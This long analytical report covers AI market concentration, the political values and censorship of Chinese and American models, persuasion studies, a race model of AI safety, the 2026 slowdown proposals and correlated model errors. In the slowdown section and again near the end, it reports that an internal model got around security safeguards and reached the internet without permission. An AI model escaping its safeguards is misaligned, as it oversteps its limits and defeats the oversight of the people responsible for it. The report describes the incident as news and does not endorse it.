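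Statements about avoiding harm to others accounted for the largest single part of the gap on the moral foundations survey. The models and the Americans rated these statements much higher than the Chinese participants did, and leaving them out narrowed the gap by about a third. On the World Values Survey, the models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment. Haslett and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers train on much of the same English text, may copy answers from American models, and use similar methods to make models harmless. They could not check this because developers keep their training data secret.

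Five models, including GPT-4o and an older DeepSeek model, refused some of the World Values Survey questions, so that comparison covers only the other 15. The moral foundations survey also separates the two nationalities poorly. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, though the models leaned toward American answers much more strongly. An earlier comparison by Xuelin Liu and colleagues, which Haslett and colleagues discuss, found individualist values in American models and collectivist values in Chinese ones, but it covered only two models from each country, and its human sample was 30 Chinese students.

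The 19 questions from the World Values Survey leave out political systems and national security, partly because the survey has no Chinese answers on those subjects. A Chinese model can give a typical American answer about divorce and still refuse to discuss the Communist Party.

### Censorship on topics sensitive to Beijing

Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid content that harms the nation's image or encourages people to overturn the socialist system. Companies must register these services before launch. By November 2025, they had registered 611 services and 306 apps, according to the research institute CEIAS.

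Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10 to 60 percent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent, while the five American models refused 0 to 2.8 percent of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

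The differences were much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot fully explain them. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was a version from before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that this does not prove the rules caused the refusals.

An experiment on newer models better isolates the effect of a request's subject. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests about China and 24 percent of those about a foreign democracy. The four American models refused 23 percent of the requests about China and none of the others. Moonshot's Kimi, for instance, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese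 cities it pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests to organise people and 33 percent of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people even when the activity supported the government. Research on Chinese social media has similarly found that censors leave up much criticism of the government but remove posts that could help people act together.

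The Chinese models' caution did not clearly extend to politics in general. Liu and colleagues compared how often models refused harmful political requests with how often they refused other harmful requests. The gap between these two rates showed no statistically significant difference between Chinese and American models, and the difference almost vanished when they left out two of the American models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, and ten of the models handled these claims much like any other political topic. Censorship partly explained the low scores of two Chinese developers.

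Counting only refusals misses less obvious censorship. Researchers at the University of Southern California asked DeepSeek's R1 model more than 600 sensitive questions, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. Fewer than 2 percent produced no answer at all, but over 11 percent of the answers did not match the question or the model's own written reasoning. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the Chinese models avoided political questions without openly refusing far more often in Chinese (23 percent of answers) than in English (2 percent).

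A government can also influence models that its companies did not make. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu note that widely used training data contains Chinese government positions. Beijing can gain this kind of influence by publishing a lot of text, even if it has no share of the model market.

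The evidence supports the view that developers shape their models' answers, but mainly on a narrow set of subjects. Chinese developers restrict how their models handle Chinese politics, but on personal morality those models resemble American ones.

### What a conversation can change

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants talked by text with an AI model, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed something unpolitical. In the three experiments that measured opinions, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the results in points on that scale.

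| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control | How much further AI moved opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

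The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to the length and speed of a debater's, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were very poor at noticing when their partner had made things up.

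Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

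These experiments show how well AI can persuade when researchers tell it which position to argue for and pay participants for their time. In ordinary use, someone who asks a chatbot to explain a housing bill usually gets an answer that isn't meant to persuade them, and can stop reading after one paragraph. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research for the claim that ordinary chatbot conversations can shift political views, but they didn't measure the size of that effect themselves. They used only American models, so their results provide no direct evidence about Chinese ones.

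A popular app might persuade better because its maker knows a lot about each user, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive and another that found only small benefits from personalisation.

The persuasion experiments measured the effect of adding arguments, but censorship mostly withholds information. The experiments therefore don't show whether students who get no answer about Tiananmen more often look it up elsewhere or never learn what happened. Their finding that people rarely notice false claims is more relevant to invented answers, such as the one about Liu Xiaobo, because a user who believes the answer has no reason to look further.

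### What survives in a product built on the model

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can change the model's answers through written instructions, filters or further training. How much of the developer's influence remains depends partly on how the developer built it in. Liu and colleagues distinguish restrictions in the software around a model from restrictions in its parameters. A filter on DeepSeek's own website affects only that site's users, while a restriction in the parameters is present in every downloaded copy. They could not separate the effects of the two in their experiment.

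The evidence from DeepSeek's R1 is mixed. According to ChinaFile, tests found that running the model locally avoided much of the censorship, although some biases remained. Within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version it said it had modified to remove censorship and pro-Beijing bias. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues in which R1's censorship appeared in several languages and passed to models distilled from it. A start-up using a distilled model released by another company could therefore inherit some of DeepSeek's restrictions.

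A product builder also needs a reason to look for the problem. A company that makes a history app for schools would soon notice if its model refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. It might take much longer to notice that an otherwise good answer about Xinjiang leaves out the detention camps. A company that makes a shopping assistant may never test its model on either topic.

A model's general moral outlook seems harder to change with simple instructions. Haslett and colleagues tried two changes that any product builder could make: telling the model it was Chinese or American, and asking the questions in the matching language. On the World Values Survey, each change raised the model's similarity to people of that nationality by only about 0.04. Further training might achieve more, but it costs more and requires the builder to decide which values the model should have.

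The developer's influence can therefore survive in a finished product, especially if the product's builder does not care about the subject. Builders who do care can remove much of that influence from an open-weight model.

### Half of all tokens or a tenth

Most business use of AI doesn't involve contested questions. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that companies' customers are more likely to ask "Where is my order?" than to ask about Taiwan. Yaqiu Wang, a researcher on free expression at the University of Chicago, replies that political censorship also distorts the training data, so false information can spread to answers on other subjects. That is possible, but the tests of Chinese models found large differences mainly on Chinese politics.

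Suppose the world's models process a trillion tokens a day. Model A processes half of them, mostly for code. Model B processes a tenth, mostly for personal advice, such as whether to leave a husband or how to discipline a child.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 50% | 10% |
| Tokens a day | 500 billion | 100 billion |
| Portion used for personal advice | 2% | 60% |
| Advice tokens a day | 10 billion | 60 billion |
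| Advice conversations a day, at 2,000 tokens each | 5 million | 30 million |

Suppose Model A processes five times as many tokens as Model B, but Model B has six times as many conversations about how to live. Ranking them by total tokens would give the wrong order for judging which spreads its maker's values more. Chinese models' large share of tokens on OpenRouter is similarly weak evidence that they spread values, because much of that traffic comes from software developers and their programs.

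Buyl and colleagues also expect a model's outlook to matter less in engineering and the empirical sciences than in law, politics, culture and journalism. They are most concerned about one or a few models dominating a particular language, region or group of people. If nearly every school in a country used a model with 1 percent of the world's tokens, that model could have more influence there than the world's most used model.

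Influence also depends on how the model's answers differ from those of the model it replaces. The results of Haslett and colleagues suggest that switching a counselling app from an American model to a Chinese one would hardly change its advice about divorce. The same switch in a history app might greatly change its answers about 1989.

A rough calculation suggests that the effect on public opinion could be small. Suppose one million of a country's 50 million adults each have a long conversation about the same political issue with a model that favours one side. If each of them still leans 1.9 points further towards that side months later, the national average moves by 0.04 points on a 100-point scale. Even the immediate effect of 12.9 points would move it by about 0.26. The real effect of a single conversation would probably be smaller, since the 1.9 points was measured with an AI instructed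 to persuade.

The calculation covers one conversation per person, but many people use the same chatbot every day. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. That supports the premise that influence grows with use, if use is measured by people and conversations on contested subjects rather than by tokens.

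### The soft-power argument

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and was later chief scientist at Baidu, thinks that open-weight models give China a great deal of soft power, which is a country's ability to influence others by attracting them, without force or payment. In *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Gardels reports a talk in which Ng compared AI models to Hollywood films. Ng argued that someone who asks what happened in Tiananmen Square gets an answer that reflects the values of the country whose model they use.

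Ng said Chinese models are far more widely used in Africa than American ones. He expected companies that build on Chinese models to weaken America's influence over how the technology develops. He also thought the suspension of Claude Fable 5 had damaged American soft power, because it encouraged governments to look for models that no one could take away.

The Tiananmen example is the strongest case for Ng's argument about values, since Chinese models differ most from American ones on Chinese politics. We can infer little from it about the advice Chinese models give on marriage or work. Haslett and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from their surveys. They think China may struggle to project its own norms through AI, and that AI may export American liberal norms even when the models are Chinese.

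Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese computer scientist, told Gardels that models everywhere reflect local sensitivities, such as criticism of the Communist Party in China, race and gender in the West, and blasphemy in Islamic countries. Gardels concludes that Chinese open models spread partly because people can adapt them to local conditions. If he is right, the adaptability that helps these models spread also lets users replace the maker's values with their own.

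Some users treat Chinese censorship as equivalent to the limits on American models. Wang calls this a false equivalence. She told ChinaFile that American restrictions usually aim at safety and are open to public debate, at least in principle, while the Chinese state imposes its restrictions and allows no appeal. Her objection is a good reason to judge the two kinds of restriction differently, but it does not show that Chinese censorship changes many minds abroad.

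China could also gain goodwill from its models without changing anyone's views. Kevin Xu, a technology investor quoted in ChinaFile, argues that giving technology away and showing people how to build on it creates a lasting brand. Fortune (2026) describes the spread of Chinese models as a "technical form of soft power". A founder in Nairobi might think well of Chinese AI companies because Qwen saved her money, even if she has removed all of its censorship. Using a model for coding builds this kind of soft power as much as using it for advice.

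The American government wants the same benefits. Its July 2025 AI action plan called for leading open models "founded on American values". Neither government has published a measure of how much goodwill a popular model earns, so this version of the argument is plausible but largely untested.

### Faults that every copy repeats

Reliability matters for every use of a model, including writing code. A hundred accountants who misread tax forms usually make different mistakes on different days. If a hundred firms use one model and it misreads a form at one of them, it will probably misread that form at the others, because they all rely on the same parameters. Results will vary somewhat with each firm's instructions and the randomness in the model's answers, but the underlying weakness is the same.

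Suppose each AI tool misreads one in every hundred types of form. If a hundred firms use a hundred unrelated tools, each type is misread at about one firm. If they all use the same tool, one type is misread at all hundred firms and the other 99 are read correctly everywhere. The average number of errors is the same, but errors that affect every firm at once are harder for customers and regulators to deal with.

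Copies of a model can repeat its behaviour, such as the restrictions that Liu and colleagues describe. They could also repeat a tendency to invent legal cases or delete the wrong files. Naseh and colleagues found with R1 that distillation can carry a developer's choices into other models, so even a full count of a model's users could understate how many people its faults affect.

A popular developer's work on alignment therefore helps more people. Suppose two developers each reduce a serious error from two in every 100,000 requests to one. The developer with 400 million requests a day prevents 4,000 errors a day, while the one with 10 million prevents 100. The research may cost both about the same. A careless update by the larger developer would also do proportionally more harm.

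Total use is a better measure of the harm a model's mistakes can do than of its moral and political influence, because mistakes can do harm even in tasks that don't involve values. For example, a coding agent that misunderstands its instructions can destroy a company's database. But the stakes of each request still matter, since a mistake in a hospital's software is worse than a mistake in a birthday poem.

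### Why chips carry no values by themselves

An AI chip carries out the calculations that a model's parameters and software specify, and has no separate setting for the model's views on subjects such as divorce or Taiwan. The same Qwen model should give practically the same answers on Nvidia chips in Virginia as on Huawei chips in Shenzhen, though small rounding differences might occasionally change a word.

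James Wang, an investor, told ChinaFile that nearly everyone uses Nvidia's chips, including Chinese companies. Those chips have not made Chinese models more likely to discuss Tiananmen. A large American share of chip sales is therefore no evidence that American values are spreading.

Chips affect which values spread only through what people do with them. A seller or its government could require a buyer to use certain models, and a cloud company could refuse to host others. A country with more compute can also train better models and serve more customers, which may win its developers more users. But if the Nairobi founder runs Qwen on American chips, her customers get Qwen's answers, with any changes she has made.

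## How the number of developers and the kind of customer affect safety

A few developers can agree on precautions more easily than many can, and each has fewer rivals to fear if it delays a release. With more developers, each firm has less power and customers have more alternatives. Gertz and Kilcrease therefore expect no simple relationship between concentration and security. A monopolist could keep a dangerous model away from terrorists and give safety research time to catch up, but the public would have to trust it completely. With hundreds of developers, the public wouldn't have to trust any one of them that much, but governments would struggle to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

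Precautions also cost money. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that safeguards add 5 to 16 percent to the computing cost of running leading models. A developer that drops them can charge less than its rivals, and the temptation to do so grows as more firms compete on price.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the case for fewer developers. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

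The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting precautions. When µ is 10, most differences in skill are too large for a weak team to overcome by cutting precautions, but when µ is 0.5, a careless weak team can beat a careful strong one.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind which team wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

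In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level and have the same 1/n chance of winning. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ.
- Its AI becomes more likely to fail by ε. This matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the cost is ε/n.

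Teams keep cutting precautions until a further cut would lose them as much as it gains, which happens at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they take full precautions. With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. When there are more teams, each is less careful because it is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters.

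The formula uses the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e) only as a product, so four teams with an enmity of 0.5 are exactly as safe as two with an enmity of 1. Lowering enmity can therefore substitute for having fewer developers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects.

The effect of extra teams also depends on what they know about each other. With an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

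| What each team knows | Haste matters (µ = 1), two teams | Haste matters, five teams | Skill matters (µ = 5), two teams | Skill matters, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Having more teams reduces the danger in one case, when skill matters and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

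The leading AI developers are closest to the bottom row, because they test their models on common benchmarks and release them within days or weeks of each other. In that version of the model, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. The leader therefore becomes less careful when a rival catches up, even if the number of developers stays the same.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, one team wins the whole race, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep selling models after a rival overtakes them. If coming second is almost as profitable as winning, e is low and extra teams do less harm. Teams in the model also choose their level of safety only once, no law or agreement restrains them, and precautions never help to sell the product. They count a disaster as a total loss, which probably makes the results too optimistic, because a real company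 can lose only what it is worth and other people would bear the rest.

The prospect of dominating the market could make developers less careful even before any firm dominates it. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer et al., 2025) argues that developers expect the best general model to capture most of the market, which tempts them to under-report risks and release sooner.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

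Events since September 2026 partly test the model. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling on developers to control the pace of frontier AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed almost immediately. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

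On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continue, but the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

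Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal to limit how far AI systems can exceed human intelligence and to raise the limit as safeguards improve. One measure they suggest is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that developers calculate it differently, which makes comparisons difficult (UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*). A limit based on perplexity would therefore be hard to enforce across companies.

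Much of this fits the race model. OpenAI asked for common standards so that careful companies don't lose to faster ones, and Amodei said only a law could ensure wide compliance. He proposed a legally required waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted for itself. A company might well accept a longer delay if its rivals had to accept it too.

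However, Anthropic delayed its training on its own, which no team would do in the simplest version of the model. A company might do so if it thought it was more than six weeks ahead, or if it had become more worried about the risks. There may also be a financial reason. According to UA.News, Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks slowing down helps the developers because each new AI model costs more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement, though a broker also issued a favourable rating that day.

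OpenAI's quick response is some evidence that a few developers can coordinate. But neither company's promises bind Google, Meta or any Chinese developer, and Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips for new models, opposes a slowdown. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal.

Critics suspect Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. David Sacks made that accusation in 2025, and critics repeated it in October 2026 after a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, and that business loses influence as an issue becomes politically important. Amodei wants the rules to cover only developers at or near the frontier, but he left the threshold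 to regulators. If they set it too low, the cost of compliance could drive out smaller developers and make the market more concentrated.

### Different brands, similar mistakes

Having several developers protects customers from a shared failure only if the developers' models make different mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when competing firms rely on the same algorithm. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the applicants with its own assessor or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

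A small example shows how a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring. Two firms are choosing among three applicants, who are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. Every ranking of the applicants is either correct or completely reversed. Each firm's own assessor is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the other firm's assessor, and the algorithm is right 80 percent of the time.

| Choice | Average value of firm 1's hire | Average value of firm 2's hire | Chance that someone hires the best applicant |
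|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own assessors | 5.13 | 5.13 | 91% |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 5.82 | 4.82 | 94% |
| Both use the algorithm | 5.00 | 5.00 | 80% |

Each firm hires better people on average if it uses the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, both do worse than if neither had. If the shared algorithm ranks the applicants in reverse order, the firms hire the two weaker ones, whereas an independent assessor at the second firm might have noticed the best one.

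Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under two general conditions, even if nothing unusual makes the algorithm fail. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice is on average better than its second choice. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first used a less accurate ranking.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) showed that firms choosing for themselves achieve at least half the best possible total value, however many firms there are, as long as each ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. In the example, they lose only 6 percent. When biased advice breaks the ordering condition, the possible loss grows with the severity of the bias, and it has no upper limit if the bias can be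 arbitrarily severe.

Firms could try to avoid monoculture by buying models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those models make independent mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to 12,032 questions. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. Among the 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

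Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Customers who buy the best model from each developer may therefore get less variety than they expect.

Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that used 20 different models to screen real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20 percent of applicants were rejected by all 20 firms, whereas independent random choices would have left out only 0.3 percent. Some of the applicants rejected by every firm were probably unsuitable for the job. Firms hired the best people when they used each developer's latest model, even though those models shared more errors than randomly selected ones, so accuracy can matter more than variety for a single decision.

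Newer tests have mostly had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

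Models might share errors only because some questions are hard or have a tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from tempting answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested the effect of difficulty by having models judge other models' answers. The errors of leading judges from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, and adjusting for difficulty hardly changed it. Pairs of a leading judge and an open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07.

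Other results are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But when something unlikely happens, all good forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so human experts' errors would be correlated too. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. Leading models can therefore have quite different weaknesses on some kinds of work.

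The correlation between models' errors matters most when one model checks another's work. The table assumes that each of two checkers misses 10 percent of the dangerous flaws in a piece of software. The last column uses the standard formula N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) to convert N checkers with error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent checkers.

| Error correlation | Where researchers found it | Flaws that both checkers miss, per 1,000 | Ten checkers are worth |
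|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent checkers, for comparison | 10 | 10 |
| 0.07 | A leading judge and an open-weight one | 16 | 6.1 |
| 0.42 | Leading judges from different developers | 48 | 2.1 |
| 0.68 | Copies of one model making forecasts | 71 | 1.4 |

The 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), in which ten copies of a model forecast slightly less accurately together than one copy did alone. Correlations could be different for checking software. Still, a weaker checker can be useful if it misses different flaws. Even if the open-weight checker missed 20 percent of flaws, only about 28 in 1,000 would get past both it and a leading model.

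Quirke and colleagues want "judge" models to assess thousands of specialised models, and "router" systems to send each request to the most suitable one. Several of the researchers work at Martian, which builds such routers. They support the idea with Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. But the theorem assumes that voters make errors independently, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that many models do not.

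### A developer too important to punish

Few customers depended on Claude Fable 5 when the American government suspended it in June 2026. Suspending it would have been much harder if half the country's hospitals had used the model for years. A regulator that can't switch off a service without harming patients has lost its strongest sanction, and the developer knows this. Gertz and Kilcrease call a monopolist in powerful AI the epitome of "too big to fail" and expect that it could resist rules it dislikes.

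A developer can have this protection without being a monopolist. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, among others, and its investments in OpenAI came with commitments to buy Nvidia chips. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that trouble at one important company could quickly spread to others through such ties. A government might then rescue a badly run developer to protect the other companies.

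A dominant developer could also gain political power. It could spend its profits on lobbying for rules that keep rivals out, and then use the extra profits for more lobbying. Officials who relied on its models and experts would find it hard to challenge its account of the risks.

Powerful AI could also remove an older check on political power. A leader who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers, police and officials to obey, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do most of these people's work, the leader would need only the cooperation of whoever controlled the systems. This danger depends on AI becoming far more capable and reliable than it is now, so today's market shares are weak evidence of how likely it is.

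Sacks took the opposite view of the market in 2025, calling competition among five major American companies at the frontier a "Goldilocks" situation, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. He thought competition brought out the best in the companies and had so far avoided a monopoly that held all the power. He also expected open models to offer 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost, though he accepted that the situation could change.

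Five rivals protect customers from depending on one company, but they offer less protection against a government that abuses its power, because all five are American and one law could bind them all. Sacks also treated vigorous competition as good in itself, but in the race model five teams are usually more dangerous than two.

The two sides disagree partly because they are counting different companies. The race model includes only developers that could reach a powerful new capability first. A customer's dependence is related to the number of acceptable substitutes, including models that are a year behind. A market with three frontier developers and dozens of good followers would have fewer racers than Sacks's five and still give customers plenty of choice.

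Followers affect the race too, since they can make the leaders less careful by catching up. But Gertz and Kilcrease point out that if followers can quickly copy each advance, the leaders have less reason to spend billions on the next one, which could slow the race. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether investors are paying for a long-term prize or for the next year's sales.

### What four kinds of customer demand

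Precautions don't have to slow a developer down if customers will pay for them. Gertz and Kilcrease divide the demand for AI into four markets and argue that each rewards safety differently.

| Customer | Reasons to demand safety | Reasons not to |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Legal duties, reputation and security staff who check new software | They can't easily compare the risks of different models |
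| Consumers | Worry about their own data | They have little reason to pay for the protection of strangers |
| Governments | They bear more of the cost of a catastrophe and need reliable military systems | They may want fewer limits on military and police use |
| The developer itself | Few people have access to the model | No outside customer examines it |

Gertz and Kilcrease report that people in the AI industry generally expect businesses to become the largest market. They think this could push developers to compete on reliability, but they call the prospect of a market dominated by businesses speculative. They base their claims about what each kind of customer wants mainly on reasoning and confidential interviews, not on data about how much customers pay for safety. In the Census Bureau data they cite, only 18 percent of American businesses used AI. Some of the rest may be avoiding AI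 out of caution, but a company that doesn't buy AI doesn't reward developers for making it safer.

Some business customers seem to care more about price than security. American companies on OpenRouter moved much of their traffic to Chinese models in 2026, despite CAISI's findings that DeepSeek's security was weak. Banks and hospitals may choose differently from the many start-ups on OpenRouter. Start-ups may also dislike delays. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' promises to slow down worried some start-ups.

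Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down, although Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and OpenAI has relied more on consumers. If the type of customer decided how careful a developer was, one might expect only Anthropic to have slowed down, but two companies are too few to test the claim.

Demand from businesses is more likely to make models reliable than to prevent their misuse, because even a careful business pays mainly for the kinds of safety that benefit it. A hospital wants a model that reads scans correctly, but it gains almost nothing when the developer stops another customer from designing a pathogen.

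Governments have more reason to care about misuse, but they can also ask for fewer restrictions, so what a government wants as a customer can conflict with what it wants as a regulator. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a contract dispute over the limits on military and law-enforcement use of Anthropic's models. The US government later suspended Fable over weaknesses in its safeguards.

Outside checks are weakest when developers use their own models internally. The OpenAI model that reached the internet in September was internal, so no customer could have rejected it. An internal model adds nothing to its developer's share of sales or users, even if it is the most capable in the world. Amodei's proposed law would require developers to assess a model's risks before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.

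## Who controls the consumer product

A model reaches the public through an interface, such as a chat app, a phone's voice assistant or a company's help page. The owner of the interface may have made the model, licensed it or downloaded it, and the person typing usually can't tell which. Suppose a woman in Lyon asks the assistant on her phone to find running shoes for under €100. Before she reads an answer, the assistant's owner has made several decisions:

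- which model handles the request, and whether a cheaper one takes over at busy times
- what written instructions the model receives, for example to keep answers short or to avoid criticising a business partner
- which shops and review sites the model can search, and how it ranks the shoes
- what the owner stores about her, such as her shoe size, budget and address
- whether a shoe company can pay to appear in the answer

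The model's developer has less influence over the product. It can train the model to resist some instructions and can forbid some uses in its licence, but it normally has no control over which shops the assistant recommends.

### When the product and the model have different owners

Airbnb's customer-service agent uses 13 models, including Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*. A guest who asks for a refund sees only Airbnb's name. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "very good", fast and cheap. After this drew attention in Congress, he said that Chinese companies had no access to the data. As in the Doha example, the users count toward the product owner's share and the tokens toward the model developer's, but only Airbnb decides who gets a refund.

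Even a product's own model can come partly from another company. Cursor, a popular American coding tool, offers a model called Composer 2. Quartz reports that Cursor made it by further training a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, under a licence.

Apple controls its voice assistant, Siri, while relying on Google for the underlying model technology. In January 2026 the companies announced that Google's Gemini would form the basis of Apple's next models, which would power a more personal Siri. Apple still controls the device and decides what Siri can do on it. Google's model gets more use, but people who talk to Siri remain Apple's customers. If Apple later replaced Gemini, Google would lose all those requests at once, while Apple might lose hardly any users.

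A developer with a large share of model use can therefore still depend on a few product owners. Because Apple owns the interface, it would also decide whether Siri recommended one shop over another.

### Why people stay with a default

A default is the option people get if they don't choose one, such as the search engine already set in a new browser. Switching costs are the money, time and performance lost in replacing one supplier with another. Self-preferencing means that a platform's owner favours its own products over rivals' on that platform. *Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* (2024), a critical analysis of the browser, gives the example of Google Search, which has always been the default in Chrome. Foreclosure means using control over an input or channel to keep rivals from supplies or customers.

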